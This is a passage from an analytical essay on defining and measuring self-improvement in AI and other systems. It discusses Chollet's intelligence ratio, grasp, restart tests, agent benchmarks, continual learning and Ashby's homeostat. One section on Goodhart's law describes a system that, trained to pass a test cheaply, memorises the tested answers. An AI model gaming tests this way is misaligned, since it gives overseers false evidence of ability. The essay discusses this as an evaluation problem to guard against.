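- GD, the generalisation difficulty, which is the fraction of the solution that neither the system's initial state nor the simplest rule fitting the training data supplies;
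- P, the priors, or the fraction of the solution that the system has at the start;
- E, the relevant new information that it receives during training.

Chollet illustrates generalisation with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and then has to label −0.1, which is also "true". The shortest rule that fits the training data, "true if above 0", mislabels −0.1, while a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

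Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a GD of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.4 of experience, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs only 0.1, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) = 2. The second is therefore twice as intelligent by this measure.

For the growth clause, the skill term is closer to A(m) than Chollet's intelligence is. A chess player who practises for years becomes more skilled, even if the rate of learning stays the same. The player's intelligence, if measured again on chess, could even fall, because the player's knowledge now counts as priors and leaves little to learn. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) similarly distinguishes a flow from a stock. It defines acquisition efficiency as the useful structure a system gains per unit of work it dissipates. A system that has stopped learning has zero acquisition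 efficiency, but it still has the structure it gained earlier.

The choice of tasks is a problem here too. Chollet considers only tasks that matter to humans, and thinks that a single scale for all possible minds is a mistake. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of visual puzzles that assume only basic knowledge, such as of objects and counting. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *A Matter of Time* adapts the ratio to living things. It divides the gain in competence by the data, energy, development and time the gain required, and counts the gain only while the organism remains viable. The gain must also appear on new cases, according to a measure chosen in advance.

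### Grasp

None of these measures counts the computation a system uses when it performs a task. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, makes this the central quantity. A system's grasp of a task is the set of performance levels it can reach at each work budget, with a fixed limit on outside information:

G(λ, w) = all levels q for which W(q, λ) ≤ w

Here w is the work budget, λ is the maximum length of any hint or instruction given to the system, and W(q, λ) is the least work the system needs to reach level q within that limit. Work can be any agreed count of operations, such as steps of computation. A system with poor grasp may still succeed through what Sunehag calls grind, which takes a lot of work.

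The limit on information matters because a hint can reduce the work a system has to do. Suppose a program has to find a password of 20 binary digits by trying the possibilities in order, and the right one comes last. Without a hint, it needs 1,048,576 attempts. Each digit it is given halves that number, so the same method needs 1,024 attempts with the first ten digits and one with all twenty.

One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can match every level the second reaches without doing more work. Often neither dominates. One chess engine may play better with a second per move, and another with an hour. A score at only one time limit would not show this.

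Grasp can also account for chance. Suppose each attempt by one system succeeds with probability 0.1 and each attempt by another succeeds with probability 0.4. Every attempt takes the same amount of work, and both systems can recognise a correct answer. To succeed with 90% reliability, the first system needs up to 22 attempts and the second needs up to 5. With enough attempts, either could produce the answer, so a test with no limit on work might show no difference between them.

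Grasp fits the growth clause best of the four measures. It describes what a system can do in its present condition, with resources and outside help held constant. The work of acquiring an ability is a separate quantity. For example, building a chess endgame table, which lists the results of positions with few pieces left, takes a huge amount of computation, but an engine that has the table can look up a result almost at once. But Sunehag's measure does not specify which tasks to include or how to compare a gain on one with a loss on another.

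### Gains on some tasks and losses on others

Suppose a system's success rates on three tasks change as follows.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| After | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.685 |

The system has improved a lot if the tasks are weighted equally, but it has become worse if task A makes up 90% of its work. When B and C share the remaining weight equally, the system counts as worse once A's share passes about 64%. The weights have to come from the goal, because they cannot be derived from the success rates alone. A hospital that mostly treats broken bones should give fractures more weight than rare diseases, unless its purpose is to treat the rare diseases that other hospitals cannot.

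Engineers who choose a single performance criterion leave out everything else that matters about a system. Zadeh raised this problem in a 1958 editorial, "What Is Optimal?", according to a 2015 article in *Systems, Man & Cybernetics*. He thought that a list of several scores might suit better but would be harder to work with.

With a list of scores, we can say that a system has improved without choosing weights only if it does better on at least one task and no worse on any. *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (2019) uses a similar ordering, in which one system is at least as adaptive as another if it meets every requirement that the other meets. Many pairs of systems cannot be ranked this way, including the two rows of the table. The ordering also depends on how finely we divide the tasks. If task B consists of easy and hard cases, a system could improve on B as a whole while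 getting worse at the easy ones.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sets a milder condition, that adapting to one task must not reduce a system's competence on earlier tasks. *Adaptive Control Theory* distinguishes several degrees of this. A controller is potentially adaptive to a set of tasks if it could learn any one of them from its present condition. It is compatibly adaptive if it can still learn any of the tasks whatever it has learned before. It is jointly adaptive if, in addition, learning any one task eventually leaves it able to perform them all. A system whose success rate on task A has dropped from 0.9 to 0.7 may still be able to relearn A, but success rates measured at one moment don't show whether it can.

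### Other reasons why scores rise

A system's score can go up without the system getting better, most commonly because it has more resources. A chess engine usually plays better with an hour per move than with a second, but the extra time only moves it to a different point on the same grasp profile. Training that lets it play as well in a second as it used to in an hour changes the profile itself. Similarly, a hint about the position improves the next move without changing the engine, while storing an endgame table in the engine's memory changes what it can do in later games.

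An easier environment can also raise the score. If fish stocks recover, a fishing fleet catches more with the same boats and crews, so a fair comparison must use the same stocks and weather or correct for the difference.

A system can score well by luck when it is tested on only a few trials. If its true success rate is 50%, it has about a 17% chance of succeeding in at least seven out of ten trials. The risk grows when someone tests many versions and keeps the best. If twenty versions all have a true success rate of 50%, the chance that at least one of them succeeds in eight or more out of ten trials is about two in three. A process that keeps the top scorer can therefore appear to make progress when nothing has improved. Testing the winner again on new trials removes most of this effect.

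Finally, a system can learn to pass the test without getting closer to the goal. Sunehag calls a test sound if everything that passes it also meets the goal, and complete if everything that meets the goal passes. Suppose the goal is a program that gives the right answer for every input, and the test checks a hundred inputs. The test is complete, because a correct program passes, but it is not sound, because a program that stores those hundred answers and guesses the rest also passes. Such a program may take less work to produce than a correct one, so a system trained to pass the test with little work may well produce it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Testing on new inputs helps if the system has not seen them and they cover the goal better than the old ones did.

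### Tests as ceilings

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that a system that uses a test to choose its own changes can only become as good as that test. Their examples are coding agents that edit their own code and keep the versions that pass more tests. When the researchers ran a long search with a fixed evaluation procedure, it stalled because the best candidates had nearly the same scores, which no longer showed what changes to keep.

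In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators improve along with the agents. Each evaluator stays fixed for a period, after which the system tests rival evaluators on real examples with known answers. It replaces the current evaluator only if a rival is clearly more accurate. It then deletes all of the old evaluator's scores, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

Iacob and colleagues tried this on writing research papers, a task with no simple test of success. The same four automated reviewers judged papers from every system. On average, they accepted 21.8% of papers from an agent developed under a fixed evaluation, 38.8% from an agent developed with changing evaluators at a similar cost, and 40.5% from one whose search was about five times as long. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but the advantage remains without it. The other three accepted 42%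 of papers from the agent with the similar cost, against 26% for the fixed evaluation. The experiment measures approval by automated reviewers, which may differ from the quality of the papers.

The results on mathematical proofs were weaker. The best agent from the new system scored 4.33 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built program. But the hand-built program earned full marks on 55% of problems, compared with 48.3% for the agent.

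Changing the test during development is compatible with the growth clause as long as one compares the old and new versions of the system on the same test afterwards, as the panel of reviewers did. Otherwise the score might rise or fall because the evaluator became more lenient or stricter.

A fixed test has a ceiling only if it runs out of harder levels. A set of a hundred questions has a top score, but a test of factorising larger and larger numbers does not. Sunehag proves that, under fairly general conditions, a single fixed test can have levels that require more and more work from a given system, without limit. The proof shows only that such tests exist, and doesn't provide one for research papers, where the difficulty is finding a test that gets harder and still measures quality.

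### Why the time horizon matters

Legg and Hutter's V adds up reward over the whole future, so it already includes the benefits of anything the agent will learn. If ability means the expected final outcome with all future learning included, nobody can expect it to rise. Let R be the final outcome and Vₜ its expected value given everything known at step t. By the law of iterated expectations,

E[Vₜ₊₁ | what is known at step t] = Vₜ

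Today's estimate is already the average of the estimates one might make tomorrow. Suppose a program has an even chance of discovering a trick tomorrow. It will finish with 100 points if it finds the trick and 20 if it doesn't, so its expected final score today is 60. Tomorrow the estimate will be either 100 or 20, which still averages to 60. The estimate can rise in a particular case, but only because things went better than expected. If it rises in case after case, the observer was probably too pessimistic to begin with.

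Another example from Legg and Hutter shows how to avoid the problem. One agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 per cycle and sticks to it. A second spends 80 cycles exploring, with an average reward of 0.2, and then gets 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has a total of about 90 and the second has 36. Their totals are equal at around cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter use the example to show that which agent is better depends on how far ahead one looks.

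The second agent has learned something, but its expected total for the 1,000 cycles does not show it. Someone who knows how the agent works would expect a total of 936 both at the start and after the exploration. In a fresh test of 20 cycles, however, the agent earns 4 in its original condition and 20 in its condition after cycle 80.

The test also has to be short compared with the time the system needs to learn. In a fresh test of 1,000 cycles, the agent would earn 936 in its original condition and 1,000 in its later one. The gap looks small because the original version has time to explore during the test. Chollet avoids this problem by testing a frozen copy of what the system has learned about a task. The copy can respond to new situations but no longer learns from training. The test must still be long enough to exercise the ability being measured, since the first five moves of a chess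 game don't show how well someone plays endgames.

### Steady, average and eventual growth

Even with a good test, ability seldom rises in a straight line. Suppose five tests at equal intervals give scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. Growth is steady if ability never falls from one test to the next, so this system's growth is not steady, because its score drops twice. Its average growth is 0.075 per interval. Growth is eventual if ability stays above its starting level from some point on. These results are consistent with eventual growth, but no finite number of tests can prove it.

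Steady growth is the safest condition and the hardest to meet. It suits an autopilot, where a temporary loss of skill could cause a crash, but in other cases it would rule out useful changes. For example, a tennis player who learns a new grip often plays worse for a few weeks. Iacob and colleagues allow for a similar delay by judging each version of an agent by how well its descendants do, because some changes to its code help only later.

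Eventual growth is the weakest condition. *Adaptive Control Theory* calls a controller's interaction with a repeated task acceptable if its performance eventually becomes and stays satisfactory, however badly it starts. It also notes that such a controller could take so long to reach that point that it would be worthless.

The growth clause requires only positive average growth between two moments, so the result can depend on which moments we compare. Between the second and third tests above, the system gains 0.3, and between the third and fourth it loses 0.1. An observer should therefore choose the period before seeing the scores, and repeat the tests often enough to distinguish a lasting rise from chance variation.

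## How self-improvement differs from optimisation by a fixed process

Flint's program for finding the square root of 2 gets closer to the answer at every step. From an estimate of 1, it needs about 220 steps to close 95% of the gap. If someone sets the estimate back to 1 and runs the program again, it needs the same number of steps, however many times it has already run. The program is therefore a fixed process, a procedure that works towards a goal but is no better at doing so after a run than before it.

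### The restart test

A restart test can show whether a system is a fixed process. The task is reset to its starting point, the system keeps any changes it has undergone, and its performance is compared with that of the original system. This means running the system once from (m₀, e₀) and once from (mₙ, e₀). Repeating both runs across the stated range of circumstances gives A(m₀) and A(mₙ), so the test is a practical check of the growth clause. It does not show what caused the improvement, since a system that an engineer upgraded between the runs would also pass.

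Someone has to decide which variables belong to the task and which to the system. In the square-root program, the estimate belongs to the task, because it is the value the program is meant to compute. If someone left the estimate at 1.41421 and ran the program again, the second run would finish at once, but only because nobody had reset the task.

The range of tasks also matters. Suppose the program saved each answer in a table and checked the table before calculating. It would answer a second request for the square root of 2 immediately, but would take as long as before to calculate the square root of 3. Whether this is a useful improvement depends on how often requests repeat.

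The test nearly restates Herbert Simon's definition of learning, in which a system changes so that it does the same task, or similar ones, better the next time. An early objection was that putting a new blade in a razor also makes the next shave better. The third clause of the definition excludes the razor, since it did not change its own blade. A system made up of a man and his razor is a harder case, because it did make the change. But each new blade only makes the shave as good as it was when the last blade was new, so there is no growth over several blades.

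### Three controllers

A simple controller illustrates the difference numerically. At each step, it measures how far a quantity is from its target and removes a fraction k of that error, so the error is multiplied by (1 − k). A run ends when less than 5% of the original error remains, and the next run starts with the error back at 100%.

The first controller always uses k = 0.1. After 28 steps 5.2% of the error remains, and after 29 steps 4.7% remains, so every run takes 29 steps.

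The second controller changes k between runs, moving it a tenth of the way from its current value to 1. Over four runs, k is 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and 0.344.

The third controller does the same, but also doubles the fraction after each update. It moves k a tenth of the way to 1, then two tenths of the remaining distance, then four tenths. Over four runs, k is 0.1, 0.19, 0.352 and 0.611.

| Controller | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
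|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed process | 29 steps | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Self-improving | 29 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Improving its own improvement | 29 | 15 | 7 | 4 |

All three controllers behave identically during the first run. A second run distinguishes the fixed process from the other two, and a third distinguishes those two from each other. Even then, the number of steps saved is a poor guide, because no run can take less than one step and so the savings must eventually shrink. The third controller saves 14 steps, then 8, then 3, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its improvement is slowing down.

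A better check is to apply the restart test one level up, resetting k to 0.1 but keeping the fraction, which has reached 0.8 by the fourth run. The controller's next two runs take 29 and 2 steps, compared with 29 and 15 originally, so it has become better at improving. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. An agent can keep accumulating knowledge with a fixed learning procedure, but recursive self-improvement requires lasting changes that make later improvements better.

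The third controller's method would soon fail. Repeated doubling takes the fraction past 1, so k overshoots, and by the ninth run the error grows more than sixfold at each step. None of the controllers checks its own performance. One unchanging rule also describes each controller if k and the fraction count as part of the state. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby starts from this point in arguing that no machine can change its own organisation.

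Engineers have long built controllers that use their past errors. Bristow's *A Survey of Iterative Learning Control* reviews two decades of designs for machines that repeat the same operation. A robot arm with a fixed controller makes the same errors each time it repeats a movement under the same conditions. An iterative learning controller records the errors and adjusts its commands for the next attempt. Because the method relies on repetition, a test on the same movement will show the improvement, but a test on a different movement may not.

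### Restart tests on AI agents

In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) ran experiments much like the restart test on agents built around language models. The agents played chess against a weakened engine. After every 16 games, each agent studied its play and revised a store of tools, strategies and notes. The model's weights stayed fixed and each game began with an empty context, so only the store carried over. In each round, the agent also played 12 test games that it could not study.

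With an empty store, an agent using Claude Fable 5 scored 37.5% in the test games, counting a draw as half a win. After 20 rounds of revision, it averaged 73.3% over the last five sets of test games. The first figure comes from only 12 games, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. Several other models stayed close to their starting scores and a few got worse, although all had the same opportunities to learn. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent.

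Some agents also lost abilities they had gained. In small-board Go, Claude Opus 5 improved a great deal until the last round, when it made a mistake building a tool and its score dropped sharply.

Singh and colleagues also measured the gain in test score per unit of learning cost, which they call plasticity. Across the board games chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 298 percentage points per $1,000 and Claude Fable 5 about 57, although Fable 5 reached the higher final score. These are rates, and the agents spent much less than $1,000 on the gains. In the dungeon game NetHack, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420, so the same agent can be self-improving at one task and not at another.

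The experiment does not show how much the agents improved by playing and how much by using more computation on their tools. This distinction matters for explaining the improvement but not for the definition of self-improvement, since both are the system's own activity.

When tasks change over time, it is harder to compare a system fairly with its old version. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by giving agents each later task both with and without access to what they had kept from earlier sessions, using the same instructions, tools and grading. An agent using the model GLM-5.1 scored an average of 0.71 with the retained material and 0.52 without it.

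The gains varied a lot by type of task: with the model Kimi K2.6, retained material added 0.33 on tasks that depended on remembering a fact, but only 0.03 on multi-step technical procedures. An agent without memory could not have known some of these facts, such as a user's preferences. The agent deserves credit for saving and using this information, but not for discovering it.

*Continual Learning Exam* shows why a test of self-improvement needs to compare an agent that keeps what it learns with one that does not. The researchers gave agents 120 professional tasks in a fixed order, each with five levels, and let them keep notes and skills throughout. The best agent passed 47.7% of the levels when it had feedback and a second attempt, but this figure alone does not show whether it improved along the way. A falling pass rate would not show a decline either, because the later levels are meant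 to be harder. The researchers say the missing experiment is to reset the agent's knowledge before each task and compare the results.

One can also vary how similar the new task is to the old one. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested AI research agents with and without their earlier experience, both on further attempts at the same task and on a new task. An agent that benefits from its experience only on the same task may have saved a partial solution without learning anything it can use elsewhere.

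### Training a neural network

Whether a neural network in training is self-improving depends on what counts as the system. Suppose engineers train a network to identify birds in photographs. It starts with random weights, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts them to reduce its errors.

If we take the system to be the network, its task is to name birds. It does this much better on new photographs with its trained weights than with its original ones, so its ability has grown. But the training procedure made the changes, so the network is like the thermostat whose lead a technician set by hand.

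If the system is the training procedure, its task is to turn random weights into a good network. Restarting the task means randomising the weights again. Apart from chance variation, the next run takes as long as the first, so the procedure is a fixed process.

If the system is the network and the training procedure together, and the goal is to name birds, the weights are part of the system's own condition. The system has changed them itself and become better at its task. These three answers do not conflict, because they concern different systems, and the second also concerns a different goal.

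Some training procedures change from one run to the next. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes two ways of training a small network with 64 adjustable numbers. In one, the size of the adjustments shrinks on a schedule until it reaches zero, after which the network no longer changes. In the other, the procedure learns from experience how large its adjustments should be, and their size never settles at zero.

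Behdin and colleagues use this example to distinguish agents that stop learning from agents that do not, but it also affects the restart test. Suppose someone randomises the weights after the first kind of training and leaves the adjustment size at zero. The procedure can no longer learn, so it has become worse at its task. After the second kind of training, the learned adjustment size might make the next run faster. The training procedure would then have improved too, but confirming this would require a second run.

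### Steering many possible worlds

In a review of *The ground of optimization*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that Flint's account leaves out learning, which is essential to agents. Kosoy regards his definition of an optimising system as the standard definition of an attractor with a redundant clause about disturbances, since every state in the basin of attraction already leads to the target.

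Kosoy describes agency as optimisation plus learning. An optimising system reaches its target in the world it occupies, whereas an agent can steer any of a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Kosoy notes that reinforcement learning theory and Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence both depend on this idea.

Suppose the second controller's corrections are twice as strong as its designer expected, so that each step multiplies the error by (1 − 2k). The first run takes 14 steps, and by the seventh run, when k is close to the ideal value of 0.5, one step is enough. But the schedule keeps raising k, so the controller overshoots more and more, and the thirtieth run takes 34 steps. An agent in Kosoy's sense would work out from the results how strong its corrections were and leave k near 0.5.

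Kosoy also insists on learning for a practical reason related to AI risk. Without it, a study of "optimisation risks" has to cover AI together with bacteria, which tend to spread infection, and runaway global warming, which would keep raising the temperature. It also has to include the possibility, which some people have worried about, that a particle accelerator could create an expanding bubble of a different kind of vacuum. These risks need very different solutions.

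Flint describes optimising systems as a class narrower than AI systems but broader than agents. Kosoy asks for an example of an AI system that optimises without being an agent, and points out that Flint's only example is a tree. The square-root program might qualify, but few people would call it AI. Kosoy argues that dangerous agents can arise even when nobody designed them as agents, but that this does not require an intermediate class.

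Kosoy also objects that a utility function describes an agent better than a target set does. In embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on, Kosoy thinks that most of the difficulty lies in defining learning without treating the agent as separate from the physical world, and that Flint's definition does not help with this.

Learning in Kosoy's sense differs from self-improvement. A robot might search an unfamiliar building for a charging point, find it, and erase its map. It can do this in many buildings, so it steers a whole class of worlds, but it is no better at the next search. The second controller gets better with every run in the conditions its designer expected, without learning anything about its surroundings.

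### Optimisation without time

Another participant in the discussion of Flint's essay objected that his definition requires time, because a system has to start outside its target set and move into it. But an optimisation problem such as "find the x that makes f(x) smallest" does not involve time, and a program can solve some problems of this kind without gradually improving an estimate. For instance, it can minimise (x − 3)² by setting the derivative, 2(x − 3), to zero, which gives x = 3. A system that tests many options in parallel and picks the best also optimises without gradually improving an estimate.

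One reply is that such a program still runs on a physical computer, which moves through a sequence of states from the question to the answer. This does not fully solve the problem, because Flint's target set has to lie within the basin of attraction, and the program's starting states need not include any that already contain the answer.

A third participant suggested using "maximise" for finding the best value by any method and "optimise" for improving step by step. This seems sensible, but it only settles which word to use, since the one-shot program finds the best x either way.

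We can tell whether a solver is good at its job from its state at a single moment, but self-improvement is a change over time, so we need to compare two moments to detect it. If one solver is faster than another, the difference counts as improvement only if the faster one used to be as slow as the other.

A one-shot solver can take part in self-improvement. Suppose a program calculates the best setting for one of its own parameters in a single operation and then adopts it. The program made no intermediate estimates, but its own calculation has made it better. The growth clause requires an earlier and a later condition but doesn't require a gradual path between them.

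This is also why a single final score cannot show self-improvement. A system may finish with a high score because it started with one. Ren and colleagues recommend tracking performance over successive versions while capping the total resources used across them.

### Is every agent a learner?

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a function from histories to actions. A history is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and the function gives the probability of each possible next action. This definition seems to remove the distinction between fixed processes and learning ones, because a program that learns chess and a program that follows fixed rules are both functions of this kind, and the definition does not single out any part of either one as the part that learns.

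To describe learning, they choose a set of simpler agents, called a basis. After each history, a learning rule selects one of these base agents, and the whole agent does what the selected one would do. For a neural network, each setting of the weights can be a base agent, and gradient descent is a learning rule that moves from one setting to another.

Abel and colleagues prove that one can see every agent as searching over a set of other agents, called a basis. For any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many bases that do not contain the agent but from which some learning rule can reproduce its behaviour.

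Even an ordinary thermostat can be described as searching between two simpler agents, one that always keeps the heating on and one that always keeps it off. The thermostat behaves exactly like a rule that selects the first agent when the room falls below 19 degrees, selects the second when it rises above 21, and otherwise keeps the current one.

Such a search stops if, after some history, the agent behaves like the same base agent from then on. If this can never happen, Abel and colleagues call the agent a continual learning agent relative to that basis. In an endless winter with unlimited fuel, the thermostat never settles on either "always on" or "always off", so it is a continual learner relative to those two. If the basis instead contains a thermostat for every possible pair of switching temperatures, the original thermostat is one of the base agents, so its search has already stopped.

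If even an ordinary thermostat can count as a learner, there may seem to be no real difference between a fixed process and a learning one. Abel and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own definition. They prove that, with rare exceptions, a problem that requires endless learning relative to one basis does not require it relative to some other basis. They give two reasons why this does not make the definition empty.

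One conjecture is that any definition involving learning and convergence must rest on some reference object, and that the choice of this object will be arbitrary. In practice the choice is limited, because engineers can only build a network of a certain size, which determines the possible settings of its weights, and they need a learning rule that a computer can carry out efficiently. On this view, the distinction between learning and not learning is real, but it is relative to the chosen reference object.

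The second reply works better for machines than for organisms, because a designer chooses the structure of a network, but nobody chose a set of base agents for a bird's brain. A biologist would have to justify the set in some other way, for example by separating changes in the connections between neurons from changes in the neurons' activity.

The restart test avoids the problem, because it does not need a basis. Write λ(h) for what an agent λ does after a history h. If the agent has been through h and someone then puts the environment back to its starting point, the agent behaves from then on like a new agent, λₕ, defined by

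λₕ(h′) = λ(hh′)

Here h′ is what happens after the restart, and hh′ is the earlier history followed by the later one. The agent passes the test if λₕ performs better than λ in the same fresh environment.

For the ordinary thermostat, λₕ and λ behave identically once the heater and room are back in their starting condition, whichever basis one uses to describe them. For the self-adjusting thermostat, λₕ overshoots less because it has a stored lead. The result still depends on the goal, the range of environments and where one draws the system boundary, but calling the ordinary thermostat's switching a "search" does not improve how well it heats a room.

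The restart test requires someone to reset the environment. As Behdin and colleagues point out, an agent in this framework can never return to an earlier history by itself. An experimenter can copy a program's memory and restart its environment, but nobody can restore last year's economy to test a government again. For systems that can't be reset, observers have to compare performance on new tasks that resemble the old ones, which is less reliable.

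### Learning that never stops

Abel and colleagues developed these ideas to define continual reinforcement learning, a class of problems in which the best agents never stop learning. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid that switched at random between ten versions with different walls and rewards. The chance of a switch was 0.001 at each step, and the agent received no signal showing which version it was in. One agent kept making adjustments of the same size, while another gradually reduced them to zero. The first earned more reward on average over 250 runs, because the second stopped adapting while the grid kept changing.

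An agent can keep learning forever without becoming more able. The first learner adjusts to each version of the grid by overwriting what it learned in the previous one. It may adapt to the hundredth switch no faster than to the first, and would then fail a restart test that began with a randomly chosen version. Conversely, a self-improving system can eventually stop learning. Behdin and colleagues mention a checkers program that has provably solved the game, so further learning could not improve its win rate. If a program had reached that level through its own practice, it would have been self-improving until then.

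Behdin and colleagues argue that systems in use should keep learning whenever they cannot reach the best possible behaviour but still receive reliable feedback. Developers usually train a system, keep its behaviour fixed, and retrain it when its performance falls too far, so performance declines and recovers in a sawtooth pattern. Behdin and colleagues want agents to decide for themselves when and how to update.

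Such agents may be hard to build. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), researchers list ten properties they would like a continually learning agent to have, and they know of no published evaluation in which a single agent showed all ten.

Much of this learning keeps performance steady as the world changes. Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose joint friction increases as it rusts. A controller with fixed behaviour eventually failed, while one that kept learning maintained its performance. The learning controller would do better on a rusty pendulum than its original version would, even though its performance over time looks flat. Its ability has therefore grown if the stated circumstances include rust. If they include only new pendulums, it may not have improved and could even have become worse.

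## Whether a system with a fixed rule can improve itself, and where the self ends

The self-adjusting thermostat gets better at heating a room, but it follows the same instructions on every run. Only the stored lead changes, so one might doubt whether the thermostat has really changed itself. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, turned this doubt into a general argument.

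### Ashby's argument

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, argued that no machine can change its own organisation. The argument has five steps, which follow the summary in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online guide to Ashby's work:

1. A system's organisation is its update rule.
2. A system that organises itself must at least change its organisation.
3. Suppose the rule depends on the system's current state. Then the true rule is a different one from the rule we first wrote down, but it is still fixed.
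4. Suppose instead that the rule depends on an input from outside. The organisation now changes with the input, but the change is not the system's own doing.
5. Suppose we count the source of the input as part of the system. The enlarged system's rule depends only on its own state, which leads back to step 3.

Step 3 is easy to check. Suppose a system in state x follows a rule fₓ, which may differ from one state to another, so that its next state is fₓ(x). If we define g(x) = fₓ(x) for every x, the single rule g gives the same next states. For the thermostat, the single rule "cut out at 20 minus the lead" covers both "cut out at 20 degrees" and "cut out at 19 degrees". A rule that changes with the date becomes a fixed rule once the state includes a clock. If chance plays a part, the fixed rule gives the probabilities of the next states.

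These steps apply equally to brains, because nothing in them is specific to machines. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of Ashby's paper, writes that Ashby wanted to refute the idea that a machine or an organism could change its organisation by itself.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from step 1. If "organisation" means the complete rule for the complete state, nothing could count as changing it in any system. People who talk about self-organisation usually mean something else. In a 1961 handout quoted on Principia Cybernetica Web, Ashby suggested that a system shows self-organisation if its behaviour becomes more redundant, roughly more predictable, the longer one records it. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) cites another definition, an increase in the amount of information needed to specify the state of a system's causal structure.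 A system with a fixed rule could meet either definition. But neither measures ability, since even a ball settling in a bowl becomes more predictable.

Ashby also considered a sense of "self-organising" much closer to self-improvement, changing from a bad way of behaving to a good one. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes his conclusion: "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense." But Ashby allowed that if a machine S is coupled to another machine x, S can be self-organising as a part of the whole.

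### Variables that jump

Ashby had described how a part could do this in a 1947 paper, fifteen years before the argument against self-organisation. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* explains that Ashby aimed to show that a strictly deterministic machine could still change its own organisation. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) gives the fullest account.

A system with a fixed rule can seem to change its rule when an observer overlooks a step function, a variable that stays constant for a time and then jumps to a new value. The electrical resistance of a fuse, for example, stays low until the current reaches a critical level, then becomes very high. Suppose an observer studies a lamp and its switch without knowing about the fuse. At first, pressing the switch turns on the lamp. After a surge blows the fuse, pressing the switch does nothing. The observer concludes that the circuit has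 changed its rule, while an electrician who includes the fuse in the state sees one rule throughout.

In general, an observer who ignores the step functions will find as many patterns of behaviour as there are combinations of their values. The other variables trigger the jumps, so the pattern can change without outside intervention. Ashby used this to settle an old dispute about whether a machine can be both determinate and capable of spontaneous change. It can, because the whole system is determinate even though the variables the observer can see appear to change their behaviour spontaneously. Ashby also proved the converse, that a completely isolated machine with several characteristic patterns of behaviour must contain step functions.

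A blown fuse is not an improvement, however. Something has to make the useful jumps last longer than the harmful ones.

### The homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that does this. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. When a magnet swings away from the centre, its unit sends the other three a current proportional to the deviation. The current pushes their magnets, which changes the currents those units send back. The machine's goal, in the sense of a target set, is to have all four magnets at the centre.

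The direction and strength of each connection determine whether the magnets stay at the centre. With good settings, they return to the centre after a push, but with bad settings, each movement causes a larger one until the magnets swing all the way out.

Each unit has a stepping switch with 25 positions, whose connection settings Ashby took from a table of random numbers. Four switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings out by about 45 degrees, a relay closes and the unit's switch moves one position at a time until the magnet comes back. The machine then keeps those settings. Ashby calls such a system ultrastable, because it replaces unstable patterns of behaviour until it reaches a stable one.

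In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung out, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three new settings failed before the fourth worked. In another test, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The machine found settings that worked with the fibre, and became unstable again when he removed it.

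The homeostat passes a restart test. If someone returns the magnets to their displaced positions but leaves the switches where they ended up, the magnets go back to the centre instead of swinging out. The improvement is narrow, because settings that suit one arrangement can fail in another. The machine also keeps no record of earlier settings. Reversing a connection twice restored the original wiring, but the unit had to search for another setting even though it had started with one that worked. Practice does not improve the search either, because the switches always step through their positions in the same way.

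Ashby compared the homeostat to an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. An ordinary autopilot connected this way would increase a small roll until the plane crashed. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll, but only until the roll became large enough to move the homeostat's switches.

Living things may work in a similar way. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, lives in a tube and feeds from water currents it creates. When the biologist Jennings released a cloud of carmine particles into the water, the animal first bent aside, then briefly reversed the current, then contracted into its tube. When it came out and met the particles again, it contracted at once, without first bending aside or reversing the current. Ashby assumed that *Stentor* contains step functions that change until something relieves the irritation, but nobody had identified them.

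### Fast and slow variables

Some variables must change much more slowly than others, but they don't have to change in jumps. In Ashby's example, someone studying a bee's flights from flower to flower ignores each wing stroke because it is too fast and the bee's ageing because it is too slow. Whether a change looks like a jump depends on the time scale. The function tanh t rises smoothly from −0.96 to 0.96 as t goes from −2 to 2, but on a graph that runs from −40 to 40 the same rise looks like a single step.

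We can therefore split the condition of a system, m, into fast variables x, which make up its behaviour, and slow variables s, which shape that behaviour. With e for the environment, as before,

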